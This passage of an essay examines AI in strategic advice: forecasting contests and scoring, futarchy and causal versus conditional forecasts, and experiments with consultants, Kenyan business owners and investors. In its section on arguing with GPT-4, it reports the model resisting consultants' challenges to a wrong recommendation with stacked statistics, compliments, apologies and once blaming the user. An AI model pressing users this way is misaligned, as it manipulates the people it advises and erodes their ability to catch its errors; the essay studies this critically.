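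The comparison is less exact when the client is an organisation. A patient who is able to decide can usually do so alone, whereas directors, employees and shareholders may each put a different value on w. Even with an accurate assessment of the company's situation, they would still have to decide whose value to use.

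## Forecasting: the most checkable part of strategy, and where checking stops

The patient choosing between surgery and monitoring needed four forecasts from medicine and one weight of their own. A company or a ministry could divide a decision in the same way if it had reliable forecasts. Doctors can base theirs on the records of thousands of similar patients, but a strategist often needs the probability of a one-off event, such as a foreign election or a rival's takeover bid. Forecasting contests test how well people and AI systems estimate such probabilities, and by late 2026 the best AI systems were doing about as well as the best people.

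### Scoring a forecast

A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of events. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster gives 80 per cent to an event that happens and 30 per cent to one that doesn't. The score is (0.04 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.065. Someone who knows nothing about the events can always score 0.25 by giving each one 50 per cent, so a forecaster who scores above 0.25 has done worse than that.

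The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 by saying so, and a worse 0.3 by claiming to be certain. Exaggerated confidence might impress an expert who is rating a business plan, but it worsens a forecaster's expected score. This is a good reason for Csaszar to want prediction benchmarks.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so they allow a fair comparison only between forecasters who answered the same ones.

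### How close AI has come to the best forecasters

LSE (2023) described a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was less accurate than a crowd of human forecasters. Two years later, AI systems were placing well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions that is open to people and machines. *British AI beats human experts in contest to predict future* (Booth, 2025) reported that a system from the start-up Mantic came eighth in summer 2025. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, reported that people took the top two places in the spring 2026 Cup and a system from the company Preseen came third.

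AI systems took the top two places in the summer 2026 Cup, which ended in September. No AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that on 20 August AI systems had been first, fourth and fifth, with people second and third. Fifty questions are too few to separate forecasters of similar skill, so the winner of a large field has probably been lucky as well as skilled.

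Metaculus, the forecasting site that runs the Cup, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the results so far.

| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
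| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The points are based on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, the professionals would lead by about 20 points if they gave the right answer a probability of 61 per cent and the bots gave it 50. A lead of 0.26 points is the difference between 50.1 per cent and 50. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time.

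The best individual people still did better than the best bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

ForecastBench, another long-running comparison, measures AI systems against superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and runs several models. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

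The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so its comparison relies on an estimate of how they would do on today's questions. Some of the questions come from prediction markets and include the market's price, so a system can score well by staying close to it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI has caught up, but Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer. The paper cites evidence from client work, which it admits is a small sample, and professional forecasters' large margins over AI on Metaculus, which had almost disappeared by spring 2026.

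AI has probably matched the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months, and it costs much less. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas a company could ask an AI hundreds of questions before a board meeting.

Progress in AI seems to be an exception. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, before the year ended. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. A forecast of 5 per cent for something that happens scores 0.95² = 0.90. One bad score proves little, because unlikely events do happen, but a company whose ten-year plan depends on what AI can do should worry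 that forecasters have repeatedly erred in the same direction.

### Whether a human partner still helps

Researchers tried to combine people and machines in forecasting before language models were good at it. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, some people predicted geopolitical events with the help of statistical models that extended past trends. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which reuses some of the data, says the competition was partly meant to test whether access to the models' predictions improved people's forecasts. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (2023), by Benjamin and colleagues, found that it did for skilled forecasters, which is augmentation in the sense used for chess and medicine. A later experiment with a language model also found augmentation. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that people in that experiment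 improved even when the researchers had told the model to be overconfident. The improvement may have come from something other than the quality of the AI's probabilities, such as people spending longer on the question.

A more recent pilot, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), included an AI-alone baseline. Ming recruited students and other adults in Berkeley, California, and put them in teams of three to forecast real events on Polymarket, a prediction market, between November 2025 and January 2026. Some teams could use one of four language models. Team members discussed the questions, but each entered their own forecast.

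Ming afterwards sorted the people who had used AI into three groups by how they had worked. "Automators" mostly adopted the model's answer. "Validators" made a guess and used the model to confirm it. "Cyborgs" went back and forth with the model, questioning its reasoning and their own.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket's price | – | 0.035 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 0.038 |
| The best two models alone | – | 0.046 |
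| Average of the four models alone | – | 0.055 |
| Automators | 24 | 0.104 |
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Validators | 9 | 0.317 |

The 42 people with AI had an average score of 0.136, slightly better than 0.147 for people without it and much worse than 0.055 for the models. As in the diagnosis trials, there was a little augmentation and clearly negative synergy. The validators did worse than they would have by answering 50 per cent to every question.

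The cyborgs beat every model in the study, which is encouraging. They explored what might upset the expected course of events, while the model handled the parts of the question that depended on data. They also scored higher than the other AI users on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing things from other people's point of view. But there were only nine of them, and teammates' forecasts are not independent. People who work this way may already be better forecasters, so teaching the style to others might not produce the same scores. The pilot also did not fix when people forecast relative to the market, and a later forecast benefits from more recent news.

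Ming also gave 30 other people a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. A larger share of them worked as cyborgs, 30 per cent compared with 21 per cent. Those who would otherwise have copied a model's answers did about as well as people without AI. Nearly everyone disliked the question-asking model.

Other recent evidence is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment on forecasting retail demand in which automated AI forecasts did best over short periods with high uncertainty. It also describes a study in which AI advice made individual forecasters more accurate but the crowd as a whole less accurate, probably because everyone moved towards the same mistakes. People and AI can still contribute different information. *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* reports that a system built by the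 investment firm Bridgewater in 2025 was less accurate than the prices on busy prediction markets, but that combining its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. Human traders had contributed to those prices, and combining them with the forecasts did not require anyone to decide when to override the AI.

Most of these experiments involved ordinary participants or older models. A better test would give Metaculus's profess

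ional forecasters the best bots and compare their forecasts with those of the same bots alone. Until someone runs that test, an organisation with a top AI forecaster has little reason to let an untrained manager adjust the AI's probabilities.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

A good forecast is still not a decision. Decision analysis, a method that consultants and engineers have used since the 1960s, turns one into the other. Experts estimate how likely each outcome would be under each action, and the client says how good each outcome would be, as a number called a utility. The analyst recommends the action with the highest expected utility:

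EU(a) = Σ P(s if the client does a) × u(s)

Here a is an action, s is a possible outcome, P is the experts' probability, u is the client's utility, and the sum is over all outcomes. The patient's choice about surgery was a small example, with w as part of the utility.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed a form of government with the same division of labour, called futarchy. His slogan for it is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Voters elect representatives, who define a measure of national welfare. The measure might start with national income and add leisure, health or the environment. Speculators then bet on how each proposed policy would affect the measure, and a policy becomes law if market prices clearly indicate that it would raise the measure.

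Suppose the measure runs from 0 to 100. In one market, traders buy and sell an asset that will pay a dollar for every point of welfare ten years from now. If the proposal fails, the exchange cancels the trades and returns the money. In a second market, traders buy and sell the same asset, but the exchange cancels the trades if the proposal passes. If the first price settles at $62 and the second at $58, traders expect the proposal to add four points, so it passes. The exchange then refunds everyone in the second market, and traders in the first wait ten years to be paid.

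Futarchy assigns nearly all the components of strategic advice. Voters and their representatives supply the value weights, traders forecast and evaluate, and a fixed rule integrates the results. Somebody still has to think of the proposals and decide what the measure includes.

Rich companies might try to get the law they want by pushing up a market price. Hanson replies that anyone who moves a price away from the evidence gives better-informed traders a chance to profit, which attracts more of them. In a laboratory experiment he ran with Ryan Oprea and David Porter, prices were no less accurate when some traders had an incentive to manipulate them. This is reassuring about markets in which other traders know enough to bet against the manipulator, but less so about a market on a specialised chip export rule, where most of the people who understand the subject may work for the companies affected.

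AI could make this kind of advice practical without a change of government. Prediction markets seldom offer conditional questions, partly because of the refunds and partly because such questions attract few customers. AI forecasters can answer as many of them as anyone wants, and Alexander notes that Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch already sell this service. It isn't clear how good the answers are. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

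### What happens after the choice

Once the welfare proposal passes, we can eventually check the forecast of 62 but not the forecast of 58, because nobody will see the country without the policy. The recommendation depended on the gap between the two figures, so checking one isn't enough to evaluate it. A system could have an excellent record on the options that clients chose and still be badly wrong about those they rejected.

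Even a perfect conditional forecast can lead someone to choose the wrong option. Alexander gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the American economy would be worse in 2027 if the Democrats won the 2026 elections. The right answer might be yes simply because a bad economy helps the opposition win and then continues. But a voter would want to know how a Democratic victory would affect the economy, which is a causal question.

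The same thing can happen to a ministry that chooses between policies A and B. Good and bad times are equally likely. The ministry can predict fairly well which are coming, and tends to use A in good times and B in bad.

| | Good times | Bad times |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A succeeds | 80% | 30% |
| Chance that B succeeds | 90% | 40% |
| How often the ministry chooses A | 80% | 20% |
| How often the ministry chooses B | 20% | 80% |

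B is better in both. But an outside forecaster who hears that the ministry has chosen A should conclude that times are probably good, so the conditional forecasts are

P(success | A) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

P(success | B) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50

These forecasts are correct, and they would earn better Brier scores than any others an outsider could make. The ministry needs a different pair of figures, the chance of success if it picked each policy regardless of the times. Statisticians write this with the word "do":

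P(success | do(A)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

P(success | do(B)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

Under its old habits the ministry succeeded 60 per cent of the time. If it reads the first pair as advice and always chooses A, its success rate falls to 55 per cent. The forecasters will soon notice and lower their figure for A. But the ministry no longer tries B, so no result will correct the 50 per cent forecast for B, and A will still look better by 55 to 50. The ministry could go on choosing the worse policy for years, with well-calibrated forecasts for everything it does.

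### Ways to get a causal answer

The blogger Dynomight has called this futarchy's fundamental flaw. Hanson considers it a minor one, because it arises only when the decision-makers know something relevant that the traders don't. In the example, traders would put A at 80 per cent and B at 90 if they knew that good times were coming, and A at 30 and B at 40 if they knew that bad times were, so they would favour B either way. Hanson would therefore let officials and their advisers trade on what they know, and have the government announce exactly when it will decide, so that prices can reflect the latest information before the decision.

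This works well if the government can share what it knows. An official deciding on chip exports may have secret intelligence about Chinese laboratories and could not trade on it in a public market without revealing some of it. AI has an advantage here, because the official could show the intelligence to an AI forecaster on a secure computer. A company that asks an outside service about a merger, without mentioning what it found in the target's accounts, will still get a forecast that leaves out those findings.

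Hanson has also suggested choosing at random in a small share of cases. Suppose the ministry tosses a coin for 10 per cent of its decisions. For this to help much, forecasters have to predict what will happen when the coin decides. The choice is then unrelated to the times, and the figures become 55 per cent for A and 65 for B. If forecasters instead predict success across all decisions, the figures only move to 68.5 per cent for A and 51.5 for B.

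Tossing a coin does little harm if decisions are frequent. Once the ministry knows that B is better, the toss still makes it choose A in 5 per cent of all decisions. Each of those choices lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, so the overall success rate falls by half a point. A retailer could easily do this with discounts, but nobody would toss a coin over a war, and a board would have trouble justifying a coin toss over a merger to shareholders. In a market, traders would also get their money back in the 90 per cent of cases without a toss, so they would have less reason to research carefully.

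Another approach is to ask for more conditional forecasts. If the AI forecasts success separately for A in good times, A in bad times and so on, the ministry can average over good and bad times and recover 55 and 65. Real decisions have many such background conditions. Ten that could each go either way make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel to forecast but manageable for an AI. Alexander says at least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works.

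It can go wrong if the list omits a condition that affects both the choice and the result, or includes one that the choice affects. For example, if policy A tends to bring on bad times, comparing A and B within bad times hides some of the harm A does. Someone has to decide which conditions come before the choice and which follow from it, and that takes a causal theory, which Felin says strategists supply and AI lacks.

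Researchers can at least test in a game whether AI can forecast the effects of a choice. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a computer game in which rival civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight. The forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts later turns. The researchers can then return to the saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's government or the gold in its treasury, and play it again. Each version has its own outcome, so they can score forecasts for both a choice and its alternative.

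An early check suggests that the models of 2025 had difficulty forecasting the effects of real interventions. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the question added a condition that changed nothing. When the game turned a civilisation into a republic, the score was 0.360, far worse than answering 50 per cent every time. The wording of the questions therefore does not explain the errors. Lee and colleagues treat these tests as demonstrations, and newer models may do better.

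The game also allows forecasts much further ahead than most contests do. Nine models averaged 0.205 on yes-or-no questions 30 turns ahead and 0.264 at 210 turns, where lower is better. At 210 turns, they did worse than if they had always answered 50 per cent. In a related analysis of the longest horizons, treasuries fell below the model's one-in-ten low estimate about half the time. A strategist who relied on that model to prepare for bad outcomes would have underestimated the risk of a low treasury.

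Freeciv is much simpler than an economy, and its computer opponents follow fixed rules. Real competitors and foreign governments change their behaviour once they see what a strategist is doing, so a model that learned to make good causal forecasts in the game could still misjudge them.

### Who writes the questions

All these methods start with a question that somebody has chosen, and a forecast can score well on a useless question. In the ministry example, an AI that predicted good and bad times perfectly would have a Brier score of zero, but its forecast wouldn't help anyone choose between A and B, because B is better in both. Decision analysts call the expected improvement from learning something before choosing the "value of information", and here it is zero. If A were better in good times, the same forecast could be very valuable.

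The value of information therefore depends on the options and on what the client wants. The Forecasting Research Institute used this kind of analysis in a 2022–2023 project to look for informative questions about AI. Public contests instead need questions that resolve soon and interest many people, so success in them is weak evidence that a forecaster would think to ask what a particular board needs to know.

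A precise question can also leave out what mattered in the original question. A forecast of China's chip imports next year could be accurate but provide little evidence about whether export controls work, because it would leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Prediction market traders already exploit the wording of the rules that settle bets, and officials whose policy depends on a measure would have stronger reasons to exploit how it is defined.

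The measure of success also has to include a dollar value for a month of technological lead. Suppose all forecasters agree that selling chips to China would bring in $10 billion and shorten the American lead by a month. Selling is the best policy if that month is worth $5 billion, but not if it is worth $15 billion. A committee that sets this value has therefore nearly made the decision before any forecaster starts work.

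Hanson leaves the job of defining welfare to elected representatives, who could amend the measure when it turned out to omit something. Such amendments complicate long-term bets. If a bet is settled using the latest definition, traders have to predict how politicians will change it. If it is settled using the old one, traders may still be paid for predicting a version of welfare that voters have rejected.

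AI already helps to write questions. Cassi's system generates its own smaller questions on the way to an answer, and Good Judgment uses AI to draft questions for its human forecasters. A client can quickly remove irrelevant questions from such a list, but it is much harder to notice that the list has no question about rented chips. The forecasters' scores would not show that anything was missing.

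## Consultants, entrepreneurs and investors using AI on business strategy

Experiments in business test more of strategic advising than forecasting contests do, because a manager who asks AI for advice has to write the question, judge the answer and act on it, while contestants are given the questions. The results of these experiments seem to conflict at first. AI seemed to help the weaker consultants most at an American consultancy, but it left the weaker business owners in a Kenyan trial worse off.

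### Two tasks at Boston Consulting Group

In May and June 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) took part in an experiment described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups, which worked without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Taking part counted towards the consultants' annual bonuses, so they had a reason to try hard.

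About half of the consultants, 385, had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market. In 90 minutes they worked through 18 questions, including proposing ten ideas, picking one, naming likely competitors and drafting a press release. In the 2023 version of the study, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more of the questions and worked 25.1 per cent faster than those without it. Graders rated their answers 38 per cent higher, or 42.5 per cent higher for consultants who also had the introduction to prompting.

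MBA students with business experience graded the work on creativity, analysis, writing and persuasiveness. Nobody made or sold the shoes, so the gain is in how good the work seemed to a reader. The ideas were also less varied with GPT-4. A grader reading one answer at a time would not notice this, but a firm whose rivals use the same model might.

All the consultants had first done a similar task without AI. The weaker half improved on their earlier scores by 43 per cent with GPT-4, and the stronger half by 17 per cent. Some of that difference would probably have appeared anyway, because people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next.

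The other 373 consultants analysed a fictional clothing company called Kleding, whose chief executive wanted to know which of three brands to invest in. They had up to an hour to read interviews with company insiders, study a spreadsheet and write a memo. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the case to mislead GPT-4. The spreadsheet seemed to favour one brand, but details in the interviews pointed to another. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5 per cent recommended the right brand, compared with about 70 per cent of those given GPT-4 and about 60 per cent of those given both GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting. With roughly 120 people in each group, the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the introduction to prompting helped consultants avoid a wrong answer.

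The experiment had no AI-alone baseline, but the Kleding result doesn't need one. Synergy can never exceed augmentation, because the better of the two members scores at least as high as the person:

P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)} ≤ P(H+A) − P(H)

Augmentation on the case was 70 − 84.5 = −14.5 points for consultants given only GPT-4 and 60 − 84.5 = −24.5 for those also given the introduction. Synergy was at least as negative, whatever GPT-4 would have scored by itself. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, human-AI teams usually gained when the human was the stronger member. These consultants were very probably stronger than GPT-4 on this case, but using it still made them less accurate. Augmentation was positive on the shoe task, so only an AI-alone result could have shown whether the consultants improved on GPT-4's answers.

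In both tasks, the researchers had already done most of the framing. In the case, the chief executive had to pick one of three brands, and a consultant who thought the real problem lay elsewhere would have earned no credit for it. That left people to choose among ideas in the shoe task and check an answer in the case.

### Arguing with GPT-4

Some of the same researchers, led by Steven Randazzo, then studied what happened when consultants questioned GPT-4's recommendation on a clothing brand. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that 72 consultants tried to check the recommendation and that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts. Stackpole (2026) says in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* that the study included 244 consultants, so apparently fewer than a third tried.

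Consultants who challenged GPT-4's recommendation mostly got a better-defended version of the same answer. GPT-4 first responded by repeating the recommendation with more statistics. If the consultant persisted, it added apologies, compliments and assurances of effort, but kept the conclusion. When asked further questions, it used a wider mix of logical argument, friendliness and claims to credibility. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then blamed the consultant for not supplying any financial data.

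The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the case may not have a correct answer, in which case GPT-4 was only defending a reasonable opinion, as a business student might. He is right about the model's age. He is also right that nobody could invest in Kleding and see what happened, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the people who wrote the case. But 84.5 per cent of the consultants without AI chose the same brand as the case writers, when guessing among three would give 33 per cent, so the material must have pointed to that brand fairly clearly.

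A model that defends its answer under pressure is only a problem when the answer is wrong. The doctors in Goh's trial did far worse than GPT-4 alone, and they might have done better if GPT-4 had defended its answers more firmly. The transcripts also don't show how much the arguing reduced accuracy, because no group received GPT-4's recommendation without being able to argue with it. Some consultants might have accepted the first answer even if they couldn't argue.

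The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and having a second AI criticise the first. Outside checks are sensible because they give the person evidence the model did not select. A second AI is less certain to help, since two models with similar training may miss the same line in an interview.

### How the consultants shared the work

Randazzo and colleagues also sorted more than 200 BCG consultants by how they had used GPT-4 on a strategic task. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI* describes the groups:

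- "Cyborgs", 60 per cent of the total, worked with GPT-4 throughout, breaking the task into steps, adding data and disputing answers.
- "Self-automators", 27 per cent, pasted everything into one or two prompts. Of these, 44 per cent handed in the result unchanged.
- "Centaurs", 14 per cent, did the analysis themselves and used GPT-4 for background, methods and polishing. One asked for the formula for a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel.

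The centaurs gave the most accurate recommendations. "Centaur" has a narrower meaning here than in chess, where a centaur could leave nearly every move to the engine. Cyborgs worked more closely with GPT-4 but were more exposed to its mistakes. Fortune (2026) reports that some asked it to check its own work, which is standard advice, and then believed its confident justification for a wrong answer.

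These results don't show that every firm should train centaurs. There were only about 30 centaurs, and they chose their own way of working, so they may have been better or more sceptical analysts to begin with. If the task was the Kleding case, as the overlap between the studies suggests, it also favoured the people who relied least on GPT-4. In Ming's forecasting pilot, where the models were much better than most of the people, the cyborgs did best. Before choosing how to work, a consultant would need to know whether the task favoured relying on the model, and nothing in the Kleding case indicated this.

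### Kenyan businesses and the choice of advice

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) measured what happened to real businesses, whereas nobody had to act on the BCG consultants' advice. They recruited 640 owners of small firms in Kenya, including food stalls, poultry farms and computer shops, through Facebook advertisements. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

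The trial randomly gave 322 owners an assistant built on GPT-4 that they could message on WhatsApp, and gave the other 318 a guide written for small businesses. Only one of the 640 later mentioned the guide when describing changes to their business, so the trial roughly compares AI advice with no advice. The assistant answered each question with three to five suggestions. It had instructions to fit its advice to local conditions, so an owner who needed capital would hear about a *chama*, an informal savings group, instead of venture capital.

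Owners asked about crop pests, customers who bought coffee on credit and never paid, and opening a photocopying shop. Many of these questions were about day-to-day management, but about a fifth concerned new business opportunities, which is closer to strategy.

The researchers surveyed revenue and profit four times over the next two months. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant had no detectable effect on average. It made owners whose businesses started below the median do nearly 10 per cent worse, while those who started above it may have done over 15 per cent better. The evidence for the gain is weaker than the evidence for the loss. Otis and colleagues give the gain a p-value of 0.07, which means that if the assistant did nothing, chance would produce an effect at least that large 7 per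 cent of the time.

Weak and strong owners sent similar numbers of messages on similar subjects. A program trained to tell the two groups apart did no better than guessing, whether it used their questions or the assistant's answers. So neither the quality of the advice nor the framing of the questions, as far as their wording shows it, seems to explain the difference.

The difference in results seems to come from how the owners used the advice. They received about 24 suggestions each on average and could act on only some. Among the weaker owners, 39 per cent of those without AI mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, and those with AI were 11.8 percentage points more likely to do so. The stronger owners made more specific changes. One found another source of power for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. MIT Sloan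 Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* attributes the losses to price cuts that reduced margins and advertising that raised costs, often without bringing in enough customers to pay for either.

An example with invented numbers shows how the same advice can have opposite effects. Suppose half of the suggestions would each raise profit by 5 per cent and the other half would each lower it by as much. An owner who acts on three good suggestions and one bad one gains 15 − 5 = 10 per cent, while one who acts on one good and three bad loses 10 per cent. Picking four at random would, on average, leave profit unchanged. So if the real mix was anything like this, the weaker owners chose worse than they would have by picking at random, perhaps because advice such as "lower your prices" is easy to understand and quick to follow. Alternatively, bad suggestions may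 have outnumbered good ones, in which case the stronger owners chose even better than their results suggest.

This also helps explain the apparent conflict with the BCG experiment. Otis and colleagues point out that earlier experiments set narrow tasks on which the AI's suggestions were nearly all useful or nearly all harmful. On the shoe questions, weak consultants could improve their answers by copying almost anything from GPT-4. In Kenya, owners had to choose which suggestions to follow, and choosing well takes some of the same judgment that had made the stronger businesses successful.

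The explanation is less certain than the results, because the researchers found it by searching the owners' own descriptions afterwards and did not randomise which suggestions anyone followed. A better test would tell some owners which suggestion to act on, chosen by the AI or at random, and let the others choose for themselves. This would also provide something like the AI-alone baseline that the trial lacks. Two months is also short. An advertising campaign costs money immediately but may bring in customers later, so some of the weaker owners' losses could have been investments.

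Still, the trial is the nearest of these experiments to real strategic advising, because the owners decided what to ask, chose among the answers and experienced the results in their own businesses. It gives some support to leaving the choice with people who already run their businesses well. Among the other owners, those given the assistant did worse than those given a guide, which almost nobody used.

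### Investors' ratings and investors' results

In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Csaszar cites his own 2024 study, in which experienced investors rated business plans written by a language model higher, on average, than plans entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator. The study compared AI alone with people alone and included no plans the two had written together, so it shows neither augmentation nor synergy. It does suggest that an entrepreneur's draft is not automatically the better starting point.

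The outcome was a rating, and the BCG experiment gives a reason to be careful with ratings. Its graders also scored the Kleding memos on how well they argued their case, and the memos written with GPT-4 scored higher even though more of them recommended the wrong brand. The entrepreneurs may also have known things about their customers that they left out of the application, which would affect the business but not the score.

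In *Data-driven Investors*, the study Felin used against Csaszar in the Utah debate, Maxime Bonelli found that venture capital firms that adopted data tools for screening start-ups shifted towards businesses similar to ones investors had backed before. Within that group, more of the companies they chose survived and raised further money. But fewer of their companies became exceptional successes.

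A venture capitalist can earn less by backing more successful companies if fewer of them are huge successes, because a few huge successes often produce most of a fund's return. In an invented example, a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 companies. Without the tools, 30 companies return $2 million each, two return $50 million each and the rest return nothing, for a total of $160 million. With the tools, 45 return $2 million each, one returns $50 million and the rest return nothing, for a total of $140 million. The fund has backed 14 more successful companies but earned $20 million less. Bonelli's finding does not establish that the firms' overall returns fell.

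The shift may have occurred because a screening tool has many examples of familiar businesses to learn from and few or none of a new kind. Survival is also much quicker to check than a company's size after ten years. But the study observed firms that chose to adopt the tools, and some may have done so because they already wanted safer investments. It also has no AI-alone baseline, since partners at the firms still made the final choice. Those partners could have used the tool to reject hopeless applications and then looked for unusual companies among the ones it scored poorly for lack of precedent. On average, they seem not to have done this, or not enough.

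### Newer models

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) also found a gain in rated quality, in a later experiment on product development at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. Professionals working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of two-person teams without it. The experiment still used models from the GPT-4 generation and relied on expert ratings, and it did not test AI working alone.

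A study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona tested whether newer models give generic advice. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that the researchers put business dilemmas to seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In some 15,000 simulations, the models had to choose between two strategies, such as long-term or short-term growth, or using technology to replace workers or to assist them. The models mostly chose the same fashionable option, although the researchers had expected the answers to vary with the company's circumstances. This often happened even when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for pros and cons.

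The clustered advice may still be sound, because one option may be better for most companies, and no business carried out the recommendations, so their results are unknown. Forcing a choice between two options also rules out a compromise that a good adviser might suggest. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both, which could be evasive or sensible. But the results suggest that newer models can still offer standard advice in wording that seems tailored to the client. In Kenya, the weaker business owners were the ones who acted on standard advice.

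The designs differ so much that the results are hard to add up:

| Study | AI-alone baseline | Outcome | Main human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, new shoe | No | Graders' ratings | Choosing and editing ideas |
| BCG, Kleding case | No, but not needed to show a loss | Agreement with a set answer | Checking |
| Kenyan trial | No | Revenue and profit, as owners reported them | Asking questions, choosing advice |
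| Csaszar's business plans | Yes, but no human–AI team | Investors' ratings | Writing the rival plans |
| Bonelli's venture capitalists | No | Survival, funding and major successes | Choosing investments |
| Procter & Gamble | No | Experts' ratings | Developing proposals |
| Esade's dilemmas | AI only | Which option the models chose | None |

The loss of accuracy on the Kleding case, the failed attempts to argue with the model and the Kenyan results all come from GPT-4 in 2023, and much better models have since replaced it. Repeating the Kleding case with one of them would not be enough. The case has been public for years, so its answer may be in the training data, and a current model that had not seen the answer might well work it out from the details in the interviews. The experiment would then measure how often consultants change a right answer to a wrong one. To test whether they can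 catch a wrong answer, researchers would need a new case that the current model gets wrong but an experienced consultant gets right, and such cases get harder to write as the models improve.

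## Acting on advice that the recipient cannot check

Anyone who buys strategic advice in parts has to combine them, often without being able to redo any of the work. The resulting plan could be bad even if each part is reliable, and some of the reasons are simple arithmetic.

### Why good parts can make a bad whole

Suppose a plan depends on five steps of reasoning, each of which is right 90 per cent of the time. If a mistake in one step makes mistakes in the others no more or less likely, the chance that all five are right is

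0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

If a plan has five steps, and each is independently right 90 per cent of the time, 41 per cent of such plans contain at least one mistake. For 90 per cent of plans to have no mistakes, each step would have to be right about 98 per cent of the time. The result also depends on how the mistakes are related. If each step is still right 90 per cent of the time but the steps only ever go wrong together, 90 per cent of plans have no mistakes. If no two steps ever go wrong in the same plan, only 50 per cent have none. Some mistakes do little harm, but a person who can't check the steps won't know which mistakes matter.

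Combining forecasts causes a different problem. Imagine a company that will profit from entering a new market only if demand grows and its main rival stays out. Good forecasters give each event a probability of 60 per cent. The probability of both can be anywhere in the range

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

which here runs from 20 to 60 per cent. If the events were unrelated, it would be 36 per cent. But growing demand is exactly what would attract the rival, so the real figure may be close to 20. Both forecasters could have perfect records and still leave the company with the wrong impression, because nobody asked them about the two events together.

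Choosing the option with the highest score also tends to make the client overestimate it. Suppose ten options are equally good, and an AI scores each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest score goes to the option with the largest upward error, and on average it overstates that option's quality by about 1.54. With a hundred options, the figure is about 2.51. This happens even though the AI's scores are right on average, because the client acts only on the highest. Real options differ in quality, so a high score is usually partly deserved and the overestimate is smaller. The client can also get a new estimate for the chosen option alone, which will be right on average if its errors are unrelated to the first ones.

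### Deception Chess

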